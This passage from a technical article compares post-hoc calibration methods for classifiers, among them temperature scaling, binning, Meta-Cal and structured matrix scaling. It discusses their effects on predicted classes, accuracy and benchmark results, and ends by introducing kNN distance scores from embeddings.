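A separate score can also be lower than any possible softmax confidence. With three classes, the largest softmax probability is at least 1/3, but a separate score can be 0.2 if the classifier is right on only a fifth of such inputs. A single probability vector can't give cat 0.2 and still predict cat, because dog or horse must then have at least 0.4. A user may reasonably ask why the answer is still cat.

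### How other corrections change the class

Suppose a correction adds a fixed offset to each class's logit, perhaps because the network underestimated how often dogs appear in the calibration set. Adding (0, 1.5, 0) to (2, 1, 0) gives (2, 2.5, 0). The probabilities become 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049, and the prediction changes from cat to dog. A dog offset of 0.5 would not have changed the prediction for this photograph, but it would have changed it for any photograph classified as cat whose dog logit was less than 0.5 below its cat logit. Any difference between class offsets, however small, can change the prediction for some inputs.

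One-versus-rest binning changes the predicted class in a less obvious way. It treats a problem with many classes as a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "cat or not?" *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) gives the formula. For each class, the method sorts the calibration examples into bins by their predicted probability for that class and records the share of each bin that belongs to the class. For a new input, it replaces each class probability with the share recorded for the matching bin, then divides these shares by their total so that they sum to one.

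Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.47 for cat, 0.41 for dog and 0.12 for horse, and the correction method uses bins of width 0.1. Of the calibration photographs with a cat probability between 0.4 and 0.5, 40% show cats, while 50% of those with a dog probability in the same range show dogs. The corresponding share for horse is 15%. Dividing 0.40, 0.50 and 0.15 by their total of 1.05 gives 0.381, 0.476 and 0.143, so the predicted class changes from cat to dog. Dividing by the same positive number preserves the order of the classes, so the change came from using a different group of photographs to correct each probability.

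If the shares for cat and dog had both been 45%, the two classes would have tied. Software that returns the first of the tied classes would then predict cat, even for a photograph whose original probabilities of (0.41, 0.47, 0.12) favored dog.

Binning can also change predictions when there are only two classes. If a bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55, all its inputs receive the same probability and therefore the same class, even though the original classifier had split them between the two. In Berta and colleagues' 832 experiments with older two-class tabular models, binning with equal numbers of examples per bin lowered accuracy by an average of 0.57 percentage points. Temperature scaling lowered it by an average of 0.01 points. Its formula cannot change the predicted class, so the likely causes are rounding and probabilities of exactly 0.5. Taking the class from the original outputs avoids these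 changes.

### Four properties that people confuse

People who say that a correction "preserves accuracy" may mean that it keeps the class of each input, the average accuracy, the order of all classes, or the refinement error. These can come apart:

| Correction | Class of each input | Average accuracy | Order of all classes | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all inputs | Same | Same | Same | Same |
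| Temperature that depends on distance | Same | Same | Same | Can fall or rise |
| Overall accuracy as every input's confidence, the rest spread evenly | Same | Same | Lost | Cannot fall, usually rises |
| Fixed class offsets | Can change | Can fall or rise | Can change | Same |
| One-versus-rest binning | Can change | Can fall or rise | Can change | Cannot fall, can rise |

Unchanged average accuracy is the weakest of these guarantees. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a study of two-class tabular problems, finds that accuracy often stays relatively stable after correction. But if a correction fixes 30 of 1,000 patients' diagnoses and makes 30 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 60 patients have a different diagnosis.

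Class offsets can change many predictions without affecting the refinement error, because subtracting the offsets recovers the original probabilities. A distance-based temperature never changes the predicted class, but it can add information to the probabilities or remove it. For example, if one input has logits (4, 2, 0) and a temperature of 2, and another has logits (2, 1, 0) and a temperature of 1, dividing by the temperature gives (2, 1, 0) for both. Their probabilities are then identical, even though the network separated the classes more clearly on the first input.

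A correction that leaves every predicted class unchanged can still change how the inputs rank by confidence. With three or more classes, even a single temperature can do this. For example, the logits (1, 0, −10) give a confidence of 0.731 and (1.6, 0, 0) a confidence of 0.712. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.881 and 0.925, so the second input ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC for failure prediction, although with two classes, as for Hu's moderators, it cannot change the order.

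### The same class can lead to a different decision

Suppose a skin classifier gives a mole a 0.97 probability of being harmless and a 0.03 probability of being a melanoma. Missing a melanoma has a loss of 20 and an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1. Dismissing the mole has an expected loss of 0.03 × 20 = 0.60, and a biopsy has an expected loss of 0.97 × 1 = 0.97, so the clinic dismisses it. If the classifier turns out to be overconfident and calibration gives a temperature of 2, the probability of melanoma rises to 0.15. The expected loss is then 3.0 for dismissal and 0.85 for a biopsy, so the patient should have the biopsy even though the predicted class is still "harmless".

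With these costs, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds 1/21, or about 0.048, far below the 0.5 at which the predicted class would change. A correction can also change what happens to a patient when the workflow uses a fixed confidence threshold. If software decides only cases with confidence above 0.95, the same correction sends this mole to a doctor, because it lowers the confidence from 0.97 to 0.85. Better probabilities are supposed to change such decisions, but a clinic that validated its workflow with the old probabilities has to test the thresholds again, even if the correction provably leaves every predicted class unchanged.

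### What the constraint costs in theory

An accuracy-preserving correction sacrifices full calibration only where the calibration data favour a different class. Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to cat, dog and horse, and of all the inputs that receive these probabilities, 35% are cats, 55% are dogs and 10% are horses. Full calibration requires (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), which would change the predicted class from cat to dog. A correction that must keep cat could output (0.35, 0.34, 0.31). Its confidence in cat would match the 35% frequency, so top-class calibration is still possible, but the probabilities for dog and horse would be wrong.

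If only 20% of these inputs were cats, even the confidence would be wrong, because it cannot fall below 1/3. With K classes, the minimum is 1/K. This limit matters most with two classes, where a classifier that is usually wrong on some group of inputs still has a confidence of at least 0.5 on them. Softmax confidence cannot fall below 1/K even for an input known to lie far from the training data.

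*Meta-Cal* (Ma and Blaschko, 2021) derives from this floor a lower bound of (1 − accuracy)/K on the calibration error of accuracy-preserving corrections, where K is the number of classes. Even if a correction could identify every wrong prediction, it could lower the confidence of those predictions only to about 1/K, while raising the confidence of correct ones to 1. The bound is 0.0064 for a network with 93.6% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 0.00024 for one with 76.2% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

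The bound uses the least favourable choice of bins, in effect one for each prediction. Ordinary top-class calibration is still possible without changing the predicted class. Even giving every prediction a confidence equal to the overall accuracy achieves it.

### Meta-Cal

Ma and Blaschko wanted to let the predicted class change without losing control of accuracy. Gaussian process calibration, an existing method, had lowered the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks by about 0.2% and had no way to limit the loss. Ma and Blaschko's method, Meta-Cal, ranks inputs by the entropy of the network's original probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes. It applies ordinary temperature scaling to inputs below an entropy threshold. For inputs above the threshold, it assigns each of the K classes a probability of 1/K and picks one at random as the prediction.

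The user can limit the damage by capping the miscoverage rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the method gives up. With a cap of 5% and 99 correctly classified calibration examples, the threshold is the 95th-lowest entropy among those examples. Alternatively, the user can set a target accuracy for inputs with entropy below the threshold, such as 97% for CIFAR-10. In 40 repeated runs, the results stayed close to the chosen cap or target.

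On ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 0.020 with temperature scaling, 0.014 with Meta-Cal when it could give up at most 5% of correct predictions, and 0.011 with Meta-Cal under a target accuracy of 85%. The Meta-Cal paper attributes the gain to the predictions that the method gives up, which it replaces with random guesses. A random guess among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, so its confidence of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, giving up 5% of the correct predictions of a network with 93.6% accuracy means discarding the right answer on about 4.7% of all inputs. Flagging the same inputs as uncertain would keep their original classes.

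### A matched comparison in image segmentation

Measuring how much the constraint hurts a correction requires comparing two corrections that are equally flexible apart from the constraint. Matrix scaling and temperature scaling are not such a pair, because with 20 classes matrix scaling has 399 free parameters and temperature scaling has one.

Matrix scaling reduces to temperature scaling if it is constrained never to change the predicted class. This is easiest to see for vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier a and offset b. If cat and dog tie for first place at a logit of t, their corrected logits must also tie. Otherwise, slightly raising the logit of the class with the lower corrected logit would make it the original prediction but not the corrected one. So a_cat × t + b_cat must equal a_dog × t + b_dog for every t, which means the two classes have the same multiplier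 and offset. The same argument applies to every pair of classes. The shared offset cancels in the softmax, and scaling every logit by the same multiplier is temperature scaling.

Kirscher and colleagues avoid this collapse by fitting a separate matrix for each predicted class. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the network predicts cat, which leads dog by 1 and horse by 2. The predicted class's leads can't be negative. The constrained version computes each new lead as a weighted sum of the old ones, plus an offset. The weights and offset are non-negative, so the new leads are too, and cat still has the highest logit. The unconstrained version can use any weights and offsets.

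The team applied both versions to segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every small cube of a scan. For each dataset, they averaged the probabilities from five networks and fitted the corrections on 50 images. They measured segmentation quality with the Dice score, which is 100 if the predicted regions exactly match the true ones and 0 if they don't overlap.

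| | Roads in aerial photographs | Brain tumours in MRI scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels changed by the unconstrained version | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Dice score, unconstrained | 75.7 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Dice score, constrained (same as before correction) | 76.7 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Log loss before correction | 0.085 | 0.522 | 0.377 |
| Log loss, unconstrained | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.335 |
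| Log loss, constrained | 0.067 | 0.007 | 0.314 |
| ECE, unconstrained | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| ECE, constrained | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.035 |

Only the road images show a clear trade-off. The unconstrained version had better probabilities there, but by only 0.002 in log loss, a tenth of either version's improvement. With two classes, the constraint also removes a larger share of the flexibility, leaving four of six parameters free. On the other two datasets, the constrained version had a slightly lower log loss and a much better segmentation. Because most of each tumour scan is background, changing one voxel in a thousand lowered the Dice score by four points, a difference that an average over all pixels can barely show.

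In principle, the unconstrained version should never have a higher log loss, since it could be given the same weights as the constrained one. Its worse results on new images must therefore come from the fitting. Fifty images may be too few for almost 8,000 parameters, although the team found that calibration metrics changed little beyond 25 images. The changed predictions also suggest poor fitting. In the team's tests of ordinary matrix scaling on street scenes, 50.4% of the changed predictions went from right to wrong and 29.5% from wrong to right. On the tumour scans, the shares were 74.8% and 18.6%. The rest went from one wrong class to another.

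The harm may be smaller for classifiers of whole images. The segmentation networks had been trained on a loss that included the Dice score, while the corrections minimised only the log loss, a mismatch that whole-image classifiers don't have. Still, the results give little reason to let a correction change classes by default. Kirscher and colleagues advise users who can accept changed classes to compare both versions of the correction on data not used to fit either.

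### Methods that average several predictions

Some ways of estimating uncertainty keep the trained network but replace its single prediction with an average:

- Test-time dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, as many networks do during training, and repeats this for several passes over the same input.
- Test-time augmentation runs the network on altered copies of the input, such as mirrored or cropped versions of a photograph.
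- A Laplace approximation treats the trained weights as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, which is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. It then averages the predictions of networks with weights drawn from that distribution.

None of these methods is guaranteed to keep the predicted class. Suppose the ordinary pass predicts cat, and three random passes give cat probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, with the rest going to dog. The average is 0.37 for cat and 0.63 for dog, so the prediction changes to dog, although two of the three random passes gave cat the higher probability.

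Averaging can change accuracy substantially. When Kirscher and colleagues averaged the probabilities of five separately trained networks, the Dice score on street scenes rose from 71.7 for a single network to 78.1. Averaging the logits instead gave 79.4, so the averaging rule also affects the predicted classes. The gains were smaller on the tumour scans, from 75.2 to 76.0 or 76.9 depending on the rule, and on the road images, from 76.3 to 76.7. Dropout, augmentation and Laplace approximations average variants of one network, which tend to make the same mistakes, so they will probably gain less. They may even lose accuracy, for example because networks drawn from a Laplace approximation often fit the data worse than the original network.

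One version of the Laplace approximation keeps the predicted class when there are only two classes. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, so the difference between the two logits has a normal distribution centred on its original value. If that value is positive, each positive difference is more likely than the negative difference of the same size, so the average probability of the predicted class stays above 0.5. With more than two classes, the prediction can change because the logits can be uncertain to different degrees. A common shortcut divides each logit by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of that logit. If the logits are (2, 1.5, 0) and only the first has any variance, a variance of 10 reduces it to 0.90 and the prediction changes to the second class.

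A user who needs the original classes can still benefit from averaging by taking the class from the ordinary pass and the score from the average. In the example with three passes, the output would be "cat" with a score of 0.37. The predicted class in a two-class softmax always has a score of at least 0.5, but the score here can be lower because it comes from the average and not from the pass that determined the class.

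## Corrections that use only the classifier's outputs

A distance-based correction needs access to the network's hidden layers and a datastore of training embeddings, so it is worth using only if it outperforms corrections based on the logits or probabilities alone. The simplest of these output-only corrections has one adjustable parameter, and the most flexible would have about a million on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

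### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes three steps:

1. Run the trained network on the calibration set and save the logits and the true labels.
2. Find the temperature T that gives these examples the lowest average log loss.
3. Divide the logits of every new input by T before applying softmax.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 as a simpler form of Platt scaling, an older two-class correction that multiplies the logit by one number and adds another.

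The second step is easier with α = 1/T, because the log loss is convex in α and so has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. If y is the true class, the log loss of one example is log(Σ exp(αz_k)) − αz_y, and its slope is

Σ p_k z_k − z_y,

where the p_k are the probabilities after scaling. At the best temperature the slope averages zero over the calibration set. The average logit of the true class then equals the average that the probabilities imply.

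Suppose 100 calibration photographs all have the logits 2, 1 and 0, though not always for the same classes. The true class has logit 2 in 52 photographs, logit 1 in 28 and logit 0 in 20, so the average logit of the true class is 1.32. The original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 imply an average of 1.58, so the network is overconfident. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, which imply an average of 1.32. Because this matches the observed average, T = 2 is the temperature with the lowest log loss, 1.020 compared with 1.088 originally. The probabilities still differ slightly from the observed frequencies of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, because a single temperature can match only one average.

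The same limitation matters more when a network is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, because the best single temperature is a compromise that may suit neither group.

The fit can also fail for technical reasons. If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, prevent this with Laplace smoothing, a standard guard against such extreme estimates. They also found that the original 2017 code often stopped before reaching the best temperature. In 1,365 experiments on tabular data, that code raised the average Brier score by 0.011, while their implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.002. The original code has since been fixed, but older papers that used it may understate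 how well temperature scaling works.

### More flexible corrections that keep the class

Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of three sets of probabilities: the temperature-scaled ones, the original ones and a uniform 1/K for every class. The fit chooses T and the weights, which sum to one. With T = 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the logits (2, 1, 0) give 0.537, 0.291 and 0.172. The predicted class stays the same because none of the three components gives another class a higher probability. The uniform component also caps the confidence, here at 0.933, however large the logits are. This cap helps when a few of the network's most confident predictions are wrong, since temperature scaling alone could lower their confidence only by lowering it for every other prediction too.

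Parameterized temperature scaling uses a small neural network to choose a temperature for each input from its logits, so it can lower the confidence of some predictions and raise that of others. However, the fit can be unreliable. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* reports that the method did worse than ordinary temperature scaling on all six CIFAR networks tested, raising the ECE from 0.052 to 0.115 on one of them, but did better on all five ImageNet networks. Zhao and colleagues tuned the method separately for each dataset and got an ECE of 0.007 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.017 for temperature scaling. Both papers used 5,000 calibration examples for CIFAR, so the amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement, but the tuning or the choice of classifier might.

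A monotone network applies the same increasing function to every logit, which guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. It learns the function's slope, which its design keeps positive, and integrates the slope numerically to get the function. The method is slow. On ImageNet, Zhao's team needed 570 seconds for 1,000 fitting steps on one processor, compared with 3.5 seconds for temperature scaling.

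Their own method, the Invertible Logits Transformation, needed 73 seconds. It replaces the guarantee with the softer penalty described earlier. On CIFAR-10 the fitted function compressed high logits. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it stretched positive logits relative to negative ones, which no single temperature can do. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration examples, the results were:

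| Correction | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1283 | 0.87 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0277 | 0.75 |
| Monotone network | 0.0056 | 0.67 |
| Invertible Logits Transformation | 0.0039 | 0.67 |

The ECE column probably makes the last two methods look better than they are. The team chose the size of each small network and other settings to minimize ECE, while temperature scaling has no such settings. The paper's main text says they ran this search on the calibration set, but its appendix says they selected by ECE on the test set, which would bias the reported values downwards. The log loss is better evidence because the team didn't use it to select settings. It shows a clear gain over temperature scaling but none over the monotone network.

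Choosing settings by ECE is also risky for a method that doesn't guarantee unchanged accuracy. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 500 calibration examples, the team varied the number of reference points at which the penalty applies. With 5 points, the ECE was 0.0086 and the classifier's error rate was 4.88%. With 100 points, the number used in the main experiments, the ECE was 0.0117 and the error rate was 4.53%. A search for the lowest ECE would therefore have picked the 5-point version, which made the classifier less accurate.

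Both methods take raw logits as input, so they can use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Part of the gain in log loss may come from this extra information, so someone who has only the probabilities may gain less.

*Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration* sorts the logits, gives each rank its own multiplier and offset, and puts the results back in the original class order. The highest logit gets the same multiplier whether it belongs to cat or dog, so every calibration example helps to fit every parameter. On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the better of its two versions reduced the ECE from 0.183 to 0.006, compared with 0.054 for temperature scaling. Fitting took up to 55 minutes with all 1,000 ranks. Using only the top 400 took just over three minutes and calibrated about as well.

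The paper's proof that the order never changes doesn't hold when logits are negative. It requires only that the multipliers and offsets never decrease from the lowest logit to the highest. With multipliers of 1 and 2 and no offsets, the logits −3 and −2 become −3 and −4, so their order reverses. The predicted class doesn't change as long as the highest logit isn't negative. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the method loses this guarantee when applied to them. Subtracting the smallest logit from all of them first restores the guarantee, because none is then negative.

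### Corrections that treat each class differently

None of these methods can correct overconfidence that is specific to one class, such as cats. Vector scaling can, because it gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling also lets one class's logit affect another's. If photographs with a high cat logit often turn out to show dogs, matrix scaling might add 0.6 times the cat logit to the dog logit. Logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for a third class would then become 2, 2.2 and 0, which changes the predicted class from cat to dog.

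Berta's team gives a theoretical reason for this flexibility. If the logits of each class follow a normal distribution, and all these distributions have the same spread and orientation, then matrix scaling can represent the exact correction. If the spread or orientation differs between classes, the exact correction includes squares and products of logits, which matrix scaling lacks. Temperature scaling is exact only in special cases.

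The practical obstacle to matrix scaling is overfitting. It has K(K + 1) parameters for K classes, which is 10,100 for CIFAR-100, where a typical calibration set has 5,000 examples. On five CIFAR-100 networks, ordinary matrix scaling raised the log loss by 8 to 38, while assigning equal probability to all 100 classes gives a log loss of only 4.6.

Structured matrix scaling, the team's solution, first applies temperature scaling. It then fits a matrix and offsets on top, with a penalty on every departure from the temperature-scaled result. There are separate penalties for the class multipliers, the offsets and the weights that mix one class's logit into another's. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as calibration data accumulate. In the simplest setting its strength is proportional to

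number of parameters in the group / number of calibration examples.

For 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the ratio of parameters to examples is 0.02 for the 100 multipliers, 0.02 for the 100 offsets, and 1.98 for the 9,900 mixing weights. With little data the method stays close to temperature scaling, and with more data it can use the whole matrix.

Structured matrix scaling lowered the log loss of all five CIFAR-100 networks, but it improved on temperature scaling much more for LeNet than for the four deeper networks. For LeNet, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.134 and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.273. For the deeper networks, temperature scaling lowered it by 0.41 to 0.96, and structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.006 to 0.027 more. Temperature scaling fits only one number, but on the deeper networks it achieved most of the reduction that any of the tested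 corrections achieved.

### What nearly 2,000 experiments found

Berta and colleagues ran their larger comparison, *CalArena*, on 1,791 pairs of a trained model and a dataset. They ranked corrections by how often each beat the others in Post-Hoc Improvement, the reduction in Brier score. Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average across the three main benchmarks with more than two classes. With two classes, Platt scaling on logits and two similar methods ranked highest. All three fit smooth curves with two or three parameters.

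The appendix reports how much each method changed accuracy. These are averages over 20 experiments on image classifiers with more than two classes, not counting ImageNet:

| Correction | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in ECE | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.089 | +0.83 ± 0.48 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.085 | +0.62 ± 0.47 |
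| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 |
| One-versus-rest binning, equal numbers per bin | −0.051 | 0.067 | −10.92 ± 8.73 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | −0.101 | −0.042 | −4.39 ± 3.62 |

A well-regularised correction that may change the predicted class can make image classifiers slightly more accurate. In the segmentation results of Kirscher and colleagues, by contrast, changing classes clearly did harm. The benchmark includes LeNet, which gains unusually much from such corrections, so a modern network will probably gain less than 0.83 points. For tabular models, accuracy changed by +0.16 ± 0.27 points in 520 experiments with older models and by +0.07 ± 0.10 points in 84 with newer ones. Neither change is clearly different from zero.

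A user who must keep the classifier's original predictions can still use structured matrix scaling by reporting each originally predicted class with its corrected probability. The Brier score of the corrected probabilities doesn't depend on which class the software reports.

ECE is a poor basis for choosing a correction because binning can improve it while making the predictions worse. On the 832 two-class experiments with older tabular models, binning with equal numbers of examples per bin had the best ECE of all 20 entries but the worst Brier score, worse than no correction. On ImageNet, it reduced ECE by 0.028, almost as much as temperature scaling, but lowered accuracy by 73.7 percentage points.

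This collapse happens because each bin is much larger than a class. The method sorts the calibration images by their probability for one class, say "goldfish", and divides them into ten bins of equal size. Only about one image in 1,000 shows a goldfish, while the top bin holds a tenth of all images. Even if that bin contains every goldfish, they make up at most about 1% of it. The same holds for every other class. After the correction, a photograph that the network confidently and correctly labelled "goldfish" has a probability of about 0.01 for goldfish and much the same for any other class whose top bin it falls into. The resulting classifier is well calibrated but useless, because it is rarely right and rarely confident.

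Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase to the calibration data, so it can give the same probability to inputs that the network had distinguished. Smooth corrections avoid this. On the older two-class tabular models, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.0023, and a version that connects the steps with sloping lines improved it by 0.0030.

The matrix methods were too slow to run on ImageNet, where ensemble temperature scaling ranked first. It reduced the Brier score by 0.0042, compared with 0.0032 for temperature scaling, but it reduced the log loss by less, 0.026 compared with 0.040. This is odd, because both methods minimise the log loss and temperature scaling is a special case of the ensemble. The ensemble has only three free parameters, so overfitting is an unlikely cause, and the fitting procedure may have missed the best weights.

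*CalArena* doesn't test the Invertible Logits Transformation, and it leaves out monotone networks because they were too slow. Zhao's team doesn't test structured matrix scaling. Neither paper can therefore show which of the two strongest output-only approaches is better, but a fair test of distance would need to include both approaches.

*CalArena* also leaves out language models. Temperature scaling worked well on the content moderators in Hu's study, but that task has only two classes. With two classes, a correction that uses only the predicted probabilities can only map each old confidence value to a new one, so more elaborate corrections have little to add unless they change the predicted class.

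### How much calibration data a correction needs

Zhao and colleagues fitted each correction to the same ImageNet network with calibration sets of three sizes. The table shows the resulting ECE, which was 0.128 before correction:

| Correction | Separate parameters for each class? | 500 examples | 5,000 examples | 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
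| Ensemble temperature scaling | No | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Monotone network | No | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Invertible Logits Transformation | No | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| One-versus-rest isotonic regression | Yes | 0.335 | 0.068 | 0.033 |
| Vector scaling | Yes | 0.434 | 0.109 | 0.047 |

With 500 examples, both class-wise methods made calibration far worse than no correction. At least half of the 1,000 classes have no example in a set that small, and in a random sample about 600 would have none. Vector scaling can lower its loss on the calibration set by pushing the probability of an absent class towards zero, because the set contains no examples of that class that would raise the loss. Test images of that class then have a very high log loss, and the average log loss rose from 0.87 to 23.5. With 5,000 random examples, only about seven classes would be absent, but most would still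 have only a few examples.

Another possible cause of vector scaling's collapse is that Zhao's team fitted its corrections to raw logits, so the class multipliers also acted on the level common to all the logits. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling never helped when fitted to raw logits, but did no harm on average when fitted to log probabilities. Penalties reduce the problem too. In *CalArena*, the vector version of the structured method matched temperature scaling on ImageNet and left accuracy unchanged.

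The table's result for temperature scaling at 25,000 examples is unreliable, probably because the search for T failed in some runs. A one-parameter fit should not get worse with five times as much data. The ECE also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.056, while the ensemble version, which contains the same temperature, was stable. The ECE of 0.028 at 5,000 examples is the fairer baseline because it varied little between runs.

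*Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration* also tested smaller calibration sets. On Inception v3, its method's ECE was barely different with 2,500 calibration examples than with 25,000. The paper found that methods that can reorder the classes lose more accuracy as the calibration set shrinks, and that most of the changed predictions have a confidence below 0.7. People often check such cases, so an arbitrary change of class is especially unwelcome there.

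### Inputs unlike the calibration set

More calibration data does not help if it comes from the wrong distribution. An output-only correction gives the same confidence to any two inputs with the same outputs. Suppose predictions with probabilities of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) are right 60% of the time on clear photographs and 40% of the time on foggy ones. A correction fitted on clear photographs gives a confidence of about 0.60 for both.

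A shift in the inputs, such as fog, often lowers accuracy without changing the logits enough to reflect the loss. In Ferdous's test on darkened photographs of food, accuracy fell almost to chance while the model's average probability hardly changed. A correction fitted on the bright photographs would have had very little information in the outputs from which to detect the drop.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) is mainly about human disagreement, but it includes results for three text classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted a temperature for each classifier on ordinary held-out examples and tested it on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with substantial ambiguity. On the pairs from the MNLI dataset, the classifiers were right only 50% to 53% of the time, and their ECE was still between 0.149 and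 0.241 after temperature scaling.

Dogah then fitted a second temperature on half of the ambiguous pairs and tested it on the other half, which lowered the ECE to between 0.041 and 0.054. The new temperatures were higher, so the first ones had left the classifiers overconfident on these pairs. The second fit also used a different loss and the votes of 100 annotators instead of single labels, and these changes could have contributed to the improvement. But this ECE counts a prediction as correct if it matches the majority label, and fitting to votes should not by itself improve agreement with majority labels, so the change in the kind of sentence pair is the more likely explanation. On pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, the new temperature lowered the ECE for two of the three classifiers and raised it for the third.

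Refitting the temperature on the new kind of input requires labels for it, and the new temperature would be too high for ordinary inputs. A correction that works for both kinds has to distinguish between them. If their logits are similar, it needs other information, such as the embedding.

### Classes that overlap

A single temperature can also fail on familiar inputs. Suppose two of 1,000 classes are dog breeds that nobody can reliably tell apart in certain photographs, so each should get a probability of 0.5. A network that has memorised its training labels may be almost certain of the first breed and give the other 999 classes roughly equal, low logits. A high temperature can lower the first breed's probability to 0.5, but it spreads the other 0.5 roughly evenly across the remaining classes. The second breed then gets about 0.0005, the same as unrelated classes such as birds and vehicles.

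*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves a general version of this for networks that fit every training label with high confidence and whose logits change little around each training example. If many classes overlap substantially, the error after temperature scaling grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, which is as bad as random guessing. Choosing the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities does not prevent this.

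Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. In one, a network had to separate two classes that overlapped almost completely, and its log loss after temperature scaling was 4.30. A very high temperature would have given both classes a probability of 0.5 and a log loss of 0.69, so the search can't have found the best temperature. The paper follows the 2017 implementation, so the cause may be the convergence fault that Berta's team later found in the original code.

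Matrix scaling can in principle correct the error in the two-breed example, because it can learn to raise the second breed's logit whenever the first breed's is high. But it would then assign too much probability to the second breed on photographs that clearly show the first, unless the logits for clear photographs differ from those for ambiguous ones.

### When people disagree about the label

Temperature scaling fits whatever labels the calibration set contains. Suppose 60% of annotators see a cat in each of 100 blurred photographs and 40% see a dog. If the calibration set records only the majority vote, all 100 photographs are labeled as cats. If the network also predicts cat each time, log loss is lowest when its confidence is 1, even though 40% of the annotators disagree.

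Dogah measured the effect with two collections of repeated labels. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each sentence pair. For each classifier, Dogah used the Brier score to measure how closely the probabilities produced by each of the two temperatures described above matched the annotators' votes. The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.003 for the three image classifiers and by 0.045 to 0.134 for the six text classifiers. For the text classifiers, the temperatures fitted to votes were at least twice as high as those fitted to single labels.

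Some of the gap for text must come from the ambiguous sentence pairs, since the first temperature was too low for them even when measured against majority labels. The image result better shows the effect of disagreement alone, because both sets of labels describe the same kind of photograph. That effect is small, probably because people rarely disagree about those photographs.

Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, left gaps at least as large for all six text classifiers because it was also fitted to the wrong target. Better labels help, and they need not cost more. The calibration set can record one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each photograph instead of the majority vote, which discards disagreement between annotators. About 60 of the 100 blurred photographs will then be labelled "cat", and the log loss will be lowest at a confidence near 0.6.

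## Measuring distance from the training data

A distance score compares a new input's embedding with those of the training examples, so it can use information that the logits leave out.

### From an embedding to a distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use a simple procedure:

1. Run every training example through the trained network once and store its embedding from the last hidden layer.
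2. Divide each stored embedding by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. Embed the new input with the same network and normalise it in the same way.
4. Find the stored embeddings nearest to it.
5. Return the distance to the k-th nearest one.

In symbols, the kNN distance is

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖,

where z is the normalised embedding of the new input x and z_(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour in the datastore. To turn the distance into a yes-or-no answer, one can set a threshold that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This requires no unfamiliar examples.

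Suppose a network that tells cats from dogs has embeddings of just two numbers, (a, b). Its output layer gives cat a logit of a − b and dog a logit of 0. After normalisation, the datastore holds three cats at (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.8, 0.6), and three dogs at (0.28, 0.96), (0, 1) and (−0.28, 0.96). Three new photographs arrive:

- Photograph A has the embedding (1.2, 0.5), which normalises to (0.92, 0.38). Its two nearest neighbours are cats at distances of 0.11 and 0.25.
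- Photograph B has the embedding (0.3, −0.4), which normalises to (0.6, −0.8). Its two nearest neighbours are cats at distances of 0.89 and 1.14.
- Photograph C has the embedding (2.1, 2.8), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Its two nearest neighbours are a cat at 0.28 and a dog at 0.36.

The network classifies A and B as cats and C as a dog, each with a confidence of 0.668. With k = 2, the kNN distances are 0.25, 1.14 and 0.36, so B stands out as unfamiliar although its logits are identical to A's.

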